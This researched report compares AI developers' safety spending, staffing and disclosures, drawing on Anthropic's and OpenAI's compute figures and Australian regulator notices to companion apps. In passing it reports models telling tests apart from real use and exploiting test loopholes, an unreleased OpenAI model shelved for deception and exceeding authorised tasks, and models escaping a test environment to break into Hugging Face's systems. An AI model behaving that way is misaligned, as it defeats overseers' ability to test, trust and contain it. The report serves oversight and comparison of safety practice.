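# Safety Investment and Evaluation Transparency at General-Purpose, Companion and Health AI Developers, and How to Rank Them

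## Three kinds of AI developer, and what can be compared

Companies that sell artificial intelligence to the public fall into roughly three groups. General-purpose developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train large models meant for many uses. Companion-app firms, such as Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, make chatbots marketed as friends, partners or fictional characters. Health AI companies, such as Wysa, OpenEvidence and Viz.ai, make software for patients or the clinicians who treat them. Regulators, parents, doctors and researchers ask all of them much the same questions: how much does the company give up to make its product safe, and how much does it publish about whether it is safe?

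A company's safety investment is the money, staff and computing power it devotes to safety, plus the revenue it chooses to forgo for safety. Its evaluation transparency is how much it publishes about its safety tests, including what it tested, how, who ran the tests and what they found. Before ranking companies on both, it helps to know what they sell and what can go wrong with it, because the same tests don't suit every product. For example, it would make little sense to require a bioweapons test for software that looks for strokes.

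### What they sell and who uses it

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Its developers earn money from subscriptions, from businesses that pay to build on their models and, at some companies, from advertising. Their users are close to a cross-section of the public. OpenAI announced in 2025 that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had passed 800 million weekly users, a figure that appears in *Counterfeit Companionship*, a critical report by the American consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company SpaceXSI (xAI until 2026), is smaller, and its features had roughly 117 million monthly users in March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March*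 (2026).

Companion apps are a newer and much smaller industry. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, report 337 active apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022. They walked through five of the most popular, paying as they went, and found subscriptions, in-app currencies and advertisements. In one, HiWaifu, a full-screen video advertisement plays every time the user opens a chat. Public Citizen, using data from the analytics firm Appfigures, reports projected revenue of just over $120 million for the whole market in 2025, or about $360,000 an app. Revenue must vary widely between apps, but the average suggests that few of these firms could afford much of a safety department.

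Their users are young. In the Appfigures data, which exclude anyone under 18, 65% are between 18 and 24. Minors use companions too. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers that Rauh and colleagues cite, 72% had tried one. Character.AI, the best-known of the firms, has claimed 20 million monthly users, and Public Citizen puts average daily use of the company's app as high as 93 minutes.

Health AI companies have less in common with one another. Wysa makes a mental-health chatbot and sells it largely to employers, insurers and health services. OpenEvidence answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature; doctors use it free, and advertisers pay. Viz.ai sells hospitals software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans. Often the patient, who bears the risk, is neither the customer nor the user. Some of these products are legally medical devices, and a regulator may require evidence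 before the company can sell them. General-purpose and companion developers don't routinely face this requirement.

### The harm each is mainly asked to prevent

With general-purpose developers, the main worry is catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. Misuse means someone using a model to build a biological weapon or mount a serious cyberattack. Loss of control means an AI system operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Harm on that scale has not happened, so tests of what a model can do have to substitute for a record of injuries. Those tests are getting less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and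 more often exploit loopholes in the test.

The harms from companion apps are smaller in scale and have already happened to particular people. Critics want the firms to prevent emotional dependence, respond properly when a user talks of self-harm, and keep sexual content away from minors. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after about ten months of using Character.AI, and his family sued the company. Emotional dependence is harder to identify. In a four-week study of nearly 1,000 people by OpenAI and MIT, participants who spent more time with a chatbot each day were lonelier and socialised less. Public Citizen takes this as a sign that the products worsen loneliness, which may be right, but lonelier people may also chat more. The firms' incentive seems clear. A firm that relies on subscriptions and advertisements does better when users stay longer,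 so its investors may see the behaviour that worries psychologists as a success.

The central harms from health AI are clinical errors and missed emergencies, where software reassures someone who should be going to hospital. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026) describes a July 2026 lawsuit in which Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleges that ChatGPT dismissed his dizziness and swings in blood pressure as "not something dangerous". He says he put off treatment for about six weeks and then nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. These allegations concern a product of OpenAI, which is not a health AI company.

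### Resources, practices, publication and outcomes

People who compare developers on "safety" tend to conflate what a company invests, what it does, what it publishes, and how its product behaves.

Resources, or safety investment, are the inputs. When OpenAI built Health in ChatGPT, a feature that connects the chatbot to a user's medical records, it had hundreds of physicians write realistic scenarios and scoring rubrics for evaluating its models. Their work is a real input, but the number of physicians is a vague measure of it, since one who gave an afternoon counts the same as one who gave a year. At companion-app firms, the main input is usually trust and safety staff, the employees and contractors who moderate content, enforce rules and build protections for users. Forgone revenue is the hardest input to see because it doesn't appear in budgets. For example, a firm that bars under-18s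 gives up the revenue they would have brought in.

Practices are what the company does with those inputs, such as checking users' ages or running a filter that catches talk of suicide. At general-purpose developers, the practice that draws the most attention is the safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it does when a model has them. The commitments in these frameworks are conditional. For example, if a model can give real help with a bioweapon, the company must have certain protections in place before release. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary.

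Safety practices also include testing. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system behave badly, for instance by putting a forbidden request inside a story. A prompt that gets past a model's protections in this way is called a jailbreak. An external evaluation is a safety test that people outside the company carry out, before or after release. Red-teaming can be part of an external evaluation, as when a company hires outsiders to attack its model. But a company can also red-team with its own staff, and an outsider can test a product by using it as an ordinary customer would.

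Publication covers the information about a developer's work that outsiders can read. The standard document is the system card (or model card), which a developer publishes with a new model to report its abilities, safety tests and safeguards. A company may also release information because a law or regulator requires it. This is called compelled disclosure, and it can reveal facts that no firm would volunteer. Voluntary publication is patchy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, finds that almost all leading developers publish their models' results on benchmarks of ability (standard sets of test questions or tasks), while results on safety and fairness benchmarks remain sparse. It also reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on disclosure, rose from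 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. That index covers training data and computing resources as well as safety, so the drop is only rough evidence that evaluation transparency fell. The index also does not measure whether the models became more dangerous.

Safety outcomes are how a product behaves, in tests or in use. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, tested Grok between November 2025 and January 2026 using accounts that posed as 13- to 17-year-olds. The testers used the app, the website and Grok's account on the social network X. They avoided sophisticated jailbreaks that most teenagers could not manage, so this was an external evaluation but hardly red-teaming. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rates Grok's overall risk as "Unacceptable". Grok offered teenagers a red panda companion called Good Rudi and had a Kids Mode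 that was supposed to restrict content. In long conversations, Good Rudi began to reply in the voices of the adult companions and gave testers access to sexual roleplay. Someone scoring only practices would have credited the company with both protections, so practices and outcomes need separate columns.

Outcomes are also hard to compare because they depend on how hard the tester tries to make a product fail. Stanford HAI notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, under ordinary use. When testers tried to jailbreak the models, safety performance dropped for all of them. Two equally safe products could therefore get different results if only one was tested with jailbreaks.

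Comparing firms requires indicators, which are single observable items such as the number of safety staff or the presence of a system card. A scorecard combines many indicators into grades, and several organisations now publish one. An accurate indicator can still be mistaken for a measure of something else. For example, the number of pages in a system card measures how much a firm publishes, but readers easily take it for a measure of how careful the firm is.

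### Where the kinds run together

The classification above goes by a company's main product, and most companies fit it. Their product lines often do not.

General-purpose developers also sell companionship. Euronews (2025) reported that xAI gave paying Grok users animated companions in July 2025, including Ani, an anime girlfriend who strips to her underwear on command. Common Sense Media found that these characters came with the usual features of a companion app, including relationship levels, "streaks" that unlock clothing, and push notifications that invite the user back to a sexual scene. Meta has put companions on Facebook and Instagram. A chatbot without an animated character can also become a companion. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users attached to it protested so strongly that OpenAI restored it for paying users.

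The harms associated with companions have spread to general-purpose products along with companion features. Public Citizen lists eleven suicides attributed to companions and "companion-like" products, including that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT and also used it for schoolwork. The largest scandal over sexual images of minors concerns Grok, another general-purpose product. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies over it in November 2026, alleging that they had deliberately left out safeguards to win users (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). SpaceXSI replied that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" misused the tool.

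General-purpose developers have also moved into health. OpenAI announced a dedicated health service in January 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026) and opened it to American adults in July, on both free and paid plans. It also sells to hospitals and clinics. In November 2026 it added computer-use agents, which operate other programs by themselves, to the version for organisations (OpenAI, *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*). OpenAI now competes with both Wysa and OpenEvidence, but its main product is still general-purpose.

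The line between companionship and health is no clearer. Replika's sign-up survey asks users about their mental health, and its marketing promises better "mental well-being". According to a Harvard case study cited by Public Citizen, the company's own research showed that heavy users tended to have serious problems such as bipolar disorder, trauma or terminal illness. Executives and investors considered but rejected turning Replika into a mental-health app, and its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, spoke of the "health and PR risks" of serving people close to crisis. The same people still use the app. Replika counts as a companion because the company chose to call it one, and so it avoids having to produce the evidence that a regulator might demand of a treatment.

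Many companion and health products also run on models that their makers rent from general-purpose developers, sometimes alongside models of their own. Large firms rent models too. In October 2026, Musk announced that Grok Bot, a SpaceXSI product, would use Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). SpaceXSI is a general-purpose developer that trains its own large models, but for this product it is building on another developer's model, as many companion start-ups do.

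### Firms or products

Because of these overlaps, anyone drawing up a comparison has to choose between comparing firms and comparing products. If the comparison is between firms, SpaceXSI is compared with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on bioweapons and loss of control, and Ani hardly figures. If it is between products, Ani is compared with Replika and Nomi on age checks and dependence. The same company could do tolerably on one list and terribly on the other without contradiction.

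The choice also determines which evidence is usable. Spending, headcount and safety frameworks are evidence about a firm, a system card is usually about a model, and outcomes are about a product as people use it. A company like Nomi has essentially one product, so the number of safety staff is some evidence about the app. At OpenAI, the same count would include both people who test for bioweapons and people who work on health answers, and no outsider could tell how many of them were involved with Health in ChatGPT.

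When a firm rents another developer's model, it is hard to decide how much credit the firm should get for that developer's tests. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 cover the model as Anthropic ran it, but not the instructions, tools or age checks that SpaceXSI adds in Grok Bot. A companion-app firm that rents a well-tested model should get some credit, because it has a better starting point than a firm that rents a poorly tested one. But instructing the model to play a jealous girlfriend, for example, can undo that advantage.

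Even a single product can be too broad a unit for comparison, because different users may get different models or content rules. SiliconANGLE reported that free users of Health in ChatGPT got GPT-5.5 Instant at the July launch, while paying users got GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI calls its strongest model for health questions. A test on a paid account would miss what most people receive. Common Sense Media similarly found that Grok's account on X had weaker content rules than the Grok app. A fair comparison of Ani with Replika would use the same test accounts, stated ages and conversation length on both, and would not count any work SpaceXSI does on bioweapons.

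## What companies' own figures show about safety spending

AI companies publish very little about what they spend on safety. In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released one percentage, 20% and 6% respectively. Both describe computing power (compute) rather than money, and they measure such different things that comparing them would mislead. Other figures on safety spending have to come from company accounts, a survey and calculations.

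### Anthropic's 6%

On 17 September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* published three statistics on how much AI research AI itself does, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and where its compute goes. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, and the company wanted others to adopt the same measures. Anthropic said it tracks compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development (R&D), as quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Computing time is easier to audit than people's attention because chip use is logged.

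Anthropic estimated that safety research took about 6% of its R&D compute between 13 and 20 July. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains what the figure covers. Anthropic excluded work that improved both a model's abilities and its safety, as well as the compute used to run its safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for misuse. Both exclusions lower the figure, and Anthropic calls the estimate conservative. The company adds that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so a share of compute is a poor guide to total effort. This point serves Anthropic's interests, but it is correct. When a researcher spends a month reading transcripts of a model's behaviour, the company pays a month's salary but uses hardly any compute.

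The rule about mixed work matters because a lot of safety work is mixed. For example, training a model to follow instructions faithfully makes it less likely to do damage and also easier to sell. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which work should count toward a possible cap on the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than let capabilities work escape the cap, and they accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect measure. A company that wants to look careful has the opposite incentive, to count mixed work as safety work. Anthropic used a strict rule, but a competitor could apply a loose one to the same work and honestly report a much higher percentage.

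A second figure, 12%, is best left out of any comparison for now because two outlets define it differently. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used in AI-driven R&D. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-driven work's share of all R&D compute, which is not a measure of safety spending. The two outlets agree on the 6% figure.

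### Turning the percentage into dollars

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough conversion into money. Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The figure in the company's filing is $9.9 billion, or 58% of the quarter's revenue, according to the Chinese business news site 钛媒体 (*Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, 2026).

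Six per cent of $9.9 billion is about $0.6 billion. This overstates spending on safety research, because the 6% applies only to R&D compute, and much of Anthropic's compute serves customers. It is unclear how much. Epoch AI has separated Anthropic's R&D compute from its other compute, but it used reporting about 2025. Quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September 2026, so that split is unlikely to still hold.

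*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) uses invented percentages to sketch what a developer's public accounts of its compute might look like. In its example, R&D takes 68% of all compute, with 64% going to work that advances capabilities and 4% to work that does not. The 4% is about 6% of the R&D total, which is close to Anthropic's estimate. The table shows how the answer depends on the split by applying the 6% to $9.9 billion under the paper's split and three others. All four splits are assumptions.

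| Share of spending that goes to R&D | R&D compute in the quarter | Safety research at 6% of R&D |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no customers at all) | $9.9 billion | $0.59 billion |
| 68% (Dean and Larsen's example) | $6.7 billion | $0.40 billion |
| 50% | $5.0 billion | $0.30 billion |
| 25% | $2.5 billion | $0.15 billion |

An estimate of roughly $150 million to $400 million for Anthropic's safety research compute in the quarter seems reasonable. Its total safety spending could be well above that, since this range excludes salaries, mixed work and safety classifiers. The classifiers alone could add a lot. Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company uses 4% of its compute on them, as much as on all non-capabilities R&D, so including them would double that company's total.

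The $9.9 billion includes $5 billion for short-term capacity, which cost significantly more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts, according to 钛媒体. If Anthropic bought this capacity mainly to serve customers, safety research's share of the spending was smaller than its share of the computing.

The week in July may not have been typical either. A large training run temporarily lowers every other activity's share of compute, and a burst of testing before a release raises testing's share. Anthropic also chose which week to report. Figures for a series of weeks would be far more informative, and the company has said it hopes to keep publishing. Even in a series, growth alone could raise safety spending. Josh You finds that Anthropic's compute spending quadruples each year, so at a constant 6% share, spending on safety research would quadruple too, without the company giving safety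 any more priority.

### What Anthropic tells investors

A prospectus should be a better source than a blog post, because investors can sue a company over a misleading one. Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026 and amended it repeatedly before selling shares in November. The documents contain extensive financial information. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, a net loss of $23.3 billion, and spending commitments of more than $895 billion, most of them for infrastructure.

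The net loss can mislead anyone calculating safety's share of costs. Rubio-Licht attributes the loss largely to computing, but the $9.9 billion compute bill was well below revenue, so computing can't explain most of it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the October version, attributes an earlier loss of about $80 billion to an accounting effect. Anthropic's share price had risen, which forced the company to revalue notes that were in effect already shares. Something similar probably happened in the third quarter. Mowshowitz also cites an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies operating costs of about $15 billion. If safety research compute cost $0.3 billion, that would be 2% of those operating costs, but only about 0.7% of everything that went into the net loss. Both percentages would be correct, so a company could report whichever it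 preferred.

The published breakdowns do not list safety spending separately. Epoch AI divides costs into R&D compute, other compute, staffing and everything else, and for Anthropic it could not separate even staffing. Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways from the prospectus include neither a safety budget nor a count of safety staff. A separate line for safety would be unusual in any company's accounts, because American accounting convention groups costs by function, such as research and development or sales, and safety is not one of the functions. A safety researcher's salary would normally go under R&D, and the compute for a misuse classifier under the cost of serving customers.

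Anthropic does disclose how it intends to decide such matters. The cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Under this structure, directors could defend spending more on safety than shareholders would like, but Anthropic isn't obliged to spend any particular amount. Mowshowitz is sceptical even of the trust, arguing that the founders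 and employees together can overrule it, and sees it as a good governance body rather than a safety body.

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the problem of AI systems with the wrong goals as a mostly ordinary one, and plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Mowshowitz considers the danger grave and would probably find most prospectuses too mild. But the complaint about costs bears directly on safety investment, since a company that expects to forgo revenue has a reason to warn the people buying its shares. Anthropic was quite blunt, however, in telling investors that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety framework, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company meets the threshold when it sees or expects its models' abilities improving at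 twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra believes that Anthropic had already crossed it.

### OpenAI's 20%, in 2026 and in 2023

OpenAI's figure is larger than Anthropic's and covers less. In August 2026, the company described a new system for monitoring its riskiest work. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system adds about 20% "to the compute cost of what it covers". OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the added cost.

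Monitoring's share of OpenAI's total compute depends on how much work the system covers. If the covered work made up a tenth of OpenAI's compute beforehand, monitoring would now take about 2% of the enlarged total. If it made up half, monitoring would take about 9%. Outsiders can't tell which is closer without knowing the coverage. OpenAI's figure also excludes safety research, which Anthropic's 6% measures, while Anthropic's excludes safety classifiers, which do a job much like monitoring. Ranking the companies by these two figures would put OpenAI first for spending on something that Anthropic did not count.

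OpenAI had used the same percentage in July 2023, when it promised in its post *Introducing Superalignment* to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike were to lead the work. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

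OpenAI's pledge covered 20% of the compute it had in mid-2023, though many people remembered it as a fifth of all the company's compute. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the pledged amount would have become a smaller share of its compute each year. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's compute spending roughly triples every year. At that rate, a sum equal to 20% of spending in 2023 would be about 7% of spending in 2024, 2% in 2025 and less than 1% in 2026.

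More recently, OpenAI's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and what it calls AI resilience. OpenAI cited this commitment in its answers to a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Foundation said in March 2026 that it would invest at least $1 billion of the money within twelve months. Resilience includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research, so some of the money will go to safety by any definition. In its survey answer, OpenAI didn't say how much would go to each area. The money is also for the wider field, so it would be odd to count it as spending on the safety of OpenAI's own products.

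### Checking the claims

The fate of the 2023 pledge is a good argument for outside checks. Anthropic says it will place independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors, and have them monitor figures such as the 6%. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) goes further and proposes that all frontier developers regularly report how much compute goes to AI R&D, safety research and customers, with third-party auditors verifying the reports. Lifland's aim is to make a slowdown enforceable, but the reports would also provide comparable figures on safety investment.

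Dean and Larsen describe how this could work. A company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, on what kind of chip and when. It would convert the different chips into a common unit, classify each job as capabilities work or not, and estimate how much capacity sat idle. It might then publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capabilities category. I think the random sample is the best part of the design, because a company that had relabelled ordinary product work as safety would risk having to describe it in public. Dean and Larsen also want the reports to move into financial disclosures or another channel where false statements are punished.

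Small shares are the hardest to verify. Dean and Larsen argue that with extra safeguards, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total compute, auditors could still tell whether capabilities work takes 64% or 20%, but they couldn't verify a safety share of 4%, because the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

### Counting people

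Staff numbers avoid some of these problems, because a safety researcher counts the same whether or not the work needs chips. The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit that grades AI companies. In its 2026 survey, it asked them for the name and purpose of each team working mainly on technical safety research, and for the approximate number of full-time technical staff, with each person counted once.

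Of the five companies that returned the survey, only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a headcount, reporting a Safety Center with "10+" technical staff. OpenAI named two leaders and listed eight subteams and projects. Anthropic listed four teams, "and more", with links to their web pages. Meta named two teams and linked to a report. The published answers include no response from Google DeepMind to this question. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which are also in the index, did not return the survey.

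Z.ai should not rank first for its answer. It received the lowest overall grade of the five respondents, and its team works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks, whereas the question was mainly about research. Its answer is useful mostly because it shows that the question could be answered. OpenAI and Anthropic surely know roughly how many safety researchers they employ. They may not want competitors to know, or they may find it hard to decide who counts because so much of their work is mixed. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI's eight subteams and projects involve 40 people or 400.

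Headcounts will also become less informative as AI does more of the work. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of its AI agents' activity each week, and only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person. Anthropic's supervision would look minimal to someone counting reviewers and close to someone counting flagged transcripts, but neither count measures whether the monitors flag the right transcripts.

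### Delay as a cost

A company can also invest in safety by delaying its own work. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them by attacking them. It added that its largest planned training run "remains on hold" while it tried out its safeguards on smaller jobs.

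The following month, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The reported problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

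OpenAI has not given a dollar figure for any of this, but the sums could be large. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $5.7 billion a month. Suppose, as a guess, that shelving a model cost a developer with that revenue 5% of one month's total. The loss would be about $280 million, roughly what Anthropic's safety research compute might cost for a whole quarter. A ranking that ignored delay could therefore miss one of a developer's largest safety costs.

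One problem with giving points for delay is that delays often follow failures. OpenAI paused after its models escaped their test environment during a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The pause also followed tests in which OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased Astra model had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Anthropic said at the time that it saw no need to slow down. Its systems may have been in better order, or it may have been less cautious, and the length of the pause doesn't show which. OpenAI might also have held back GPT-6.1 Astra even if it cared only about sales, because customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions.

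Refusing a customer is somewhat clearer evidence, because the company can see the revenue it is turning down. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after it rejected a demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But developers seem less willing than before to promise such sacrifices in advance. The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach certain dangers. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will accept embedded evaluators but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

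### Companion-app firms and health AI companies

Every figure so far comes from a general-purpose developer. The Future of Life Institute's survey included no companion-app or health AI companies. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending covers Anthropic, Z.ai and MiniMax, a Chinese developer that also runs a companion app, Talkie. But moderators' wages and the cost of age checks would fall under "staffing" or "other" in that breakdown and could not be separated out.

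Safety spending is hard even to define for health AI companies. A trial of whether a company's software catches strokes on brain scans is a safety test, but it also provides the evidence that the product works and may be a condition of being allowed to sell it. Counting the whole trial as safety investment would make medical device makers look far more committed to safety than any general-purpose developer, while applying Anthropic's rule on mixed work would exclude the trial and make the same companies look negligent. A figure from Viz.ai or Wysa would need its own definition before anyone could compare it with Anthropic's 6%.

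Most companion-app firms are tiny. The average app's projected revenue for 2025 was about $360,000, and 6% of that is under $22,000, which is not enough to employ one full-time moderator in most rich countries. A small firm could spend a larger share of its income on safety than Anthropic does and still have no safety staff working at night.

Character.AI was the firm most likely to have had a real safety budget, and its bankruptcy made some of its finances public. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Futurism, 2026) reported the company's bankruptcy announcement on 12 October. The company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. American bankruptcy law requires a company to list its assets, debts and contracts, but not to total what it spent on safety. The court papers can therefore show what Character.AI owed to a moderation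 contractor or an age-check supplier. They would not show the revenue it gave up when it ended open-ended chat for under-18s in late 2025, which may have been its largest safety cost.

Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer had won the platform at auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. If Anthropic's safety research compute cost $0.3 billion in the third quarter, Anthropic spent the equivalent of that bid about every ten days. A ranking by dollars spent on safety would put every companion-app firm at the bottom, however careful it was.

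Forty-two state attorneys general objected to Character.AI including its users' chats, many of them intimate, in the sale. Character.AI says user data will move to the buyer, except the accounts and data of under-18s. It matters more to users whether the buyer keeps the people who moderated those chats than how much Character.AI paid them. Staff numbers are available for four other companion-app services because a regulator demanded them.

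## What regulators have made companies disclose

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, demanded those staff numbers. On 16 October 2025 it sent legal notices to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, ordering them to explain how they had protected children between 1 July and 30 September that year. It published a summary of their answers in March 2026. Since 2025, California, New York and the European Union have also imposed disclosure rules on general-purpose developers, but those rules mostly concern how a company manages catastrophic risk. None of them requires a company to publish how many people work on safety.

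### The Australian notices

Section 56(2) of Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 lets eSafety order an online service to report on how it is meeting the Basic Online Safety Expectations, a set of government standards. According to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*, a firm that doesn't comply with a notice can face civil penalties, so it can't decline to answer as it might with a survey.

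eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* sets out the questions. The regulator asked how each firm checked ages, enforced its own rules, trained its models, red-teamed them, and filtered both what users typed and what the models replied. It wanted the number of people in each trust and safety role on 30 September 2025, and an error rate for every filtering tool. The table shows the answers that bear most directly on investment and testing.

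| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | None dedicated | None dedicated |
| Models red-teamed | All in use | All in use | Some | Some |
| Error rates of safety tools | None; uses other measures | "High", "medium" or "low" | Unknown or no longer recorded | None |
| Share of models the firm built itself | 33% | 44% | 17% | 0% |
| Confirmed reports of child sexual abuse material, self-harm material or pornography, July to September | 5,333 | 540 | 4 | 47 |

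Character.AI's 37 people were 16 moderators (11 contracted and 5 on its own staff), 5 engineers and 16 others. If the moderators each worked 40 hours a week, about four would be on duty at any moment, for a service that has claimed 20 million monthly users. eSafety considered even this number limited for the size of the audience.

The firms counted trust and safety staff differently. Character.AI included engineers who spent at least half their time on this work, apparently counting each as a whole person. Chai's total of 6.5 includes engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on it, and the half suggests that Chai counted fractions of people. Nomi reported that its seven staff spent time on trust and safety, but that nobody was dedicated to it. If Nomi had added up that time as Chai seems to have done, its figure would have been above zero. The gap between Character.AI's 37 and Chai's 6.5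 is too large to be explained by counting methods, but the gap between Chai and Nomi is probably smaller than it looks.

The confirmed reports are a worse indicator. They count only breaches of a firm's own rules, and Chub AI's terms of service did not mention pornography or specifically prohibit promoting self-harm, so it could not confirm breaches of either kind. All 47 of its reports concerned drawings and came from "trusted flaggers", outside bodies with recognised expertise in harmful content. A firm with lax rules, few users or a hidden report button will record few breaches, and Character.AI's 5,333 confirmed reports may reflect little more than its size.

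### Red-teaming, error rates and borrowed models

All four firms told eSafety that they red-team. Character.AI and Chai said they covered every model in use, while Nomi and Chub AI covered only some. In response to the results, Chai retrained the classifiers that screen for harmful content, and Nomi held back models that failed its self-harm checks. Chub AI made no changes in response to red-teaming during the three months. The published summary doesn't state how many attacks any firm tried or how many succeeded, so even the firms that covered every model may have tested each one only briefly.

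An error rate would have been more useful, because a filter that misses half of all suicidal messages protects users far less than one that misses 1%. No firm supplied one. Nomi said it had once had figures for some of its tools but no longer recorded them. Character.AI said its methods did not translate into an error rate, but the methods it listed included measuring precision (the share of flagged messages that really break the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking messages that the filter catches). It therefore presumably had something to report. eSafety's summary gives no figures for either measure, though the regulator withheld some sensitive information from publication.

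The answers also show how much these firms depend on other people's models. Two-thirds of Nomi's models were unmodified commercial models. About half of Character.AI's were commercial models trained further for a particular purpose, and another 15% came from online communities that adapt and share models. All of Chub AI's models came from such communities, and Chub AI had trained 56% of them further itself. eSafety holds a firm responsible for filtering inputs and outputs regardless of who built the model. Relying on a partner can leave gaps in that filtering. An outside partner hosted one of Chai's models and ran the safety checks, but by Chai's account the partner checked what users typed and not what the model replied.

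eSafety reported most of its findings on filtering as percentages of each company's models. It did not publish the number of models, but the percentages are consistent with nine at Chai and six at Nomi, so a single model would change the result by 11 or 17 points, respectively. The percentages also don't account for how much people use each model. Nomi screened prompts for self-harm on half of its models, and the unscreened half included what eSafety calls its main proprietary model. If most conversations ran through that model, the filter covered fewer than half of them.

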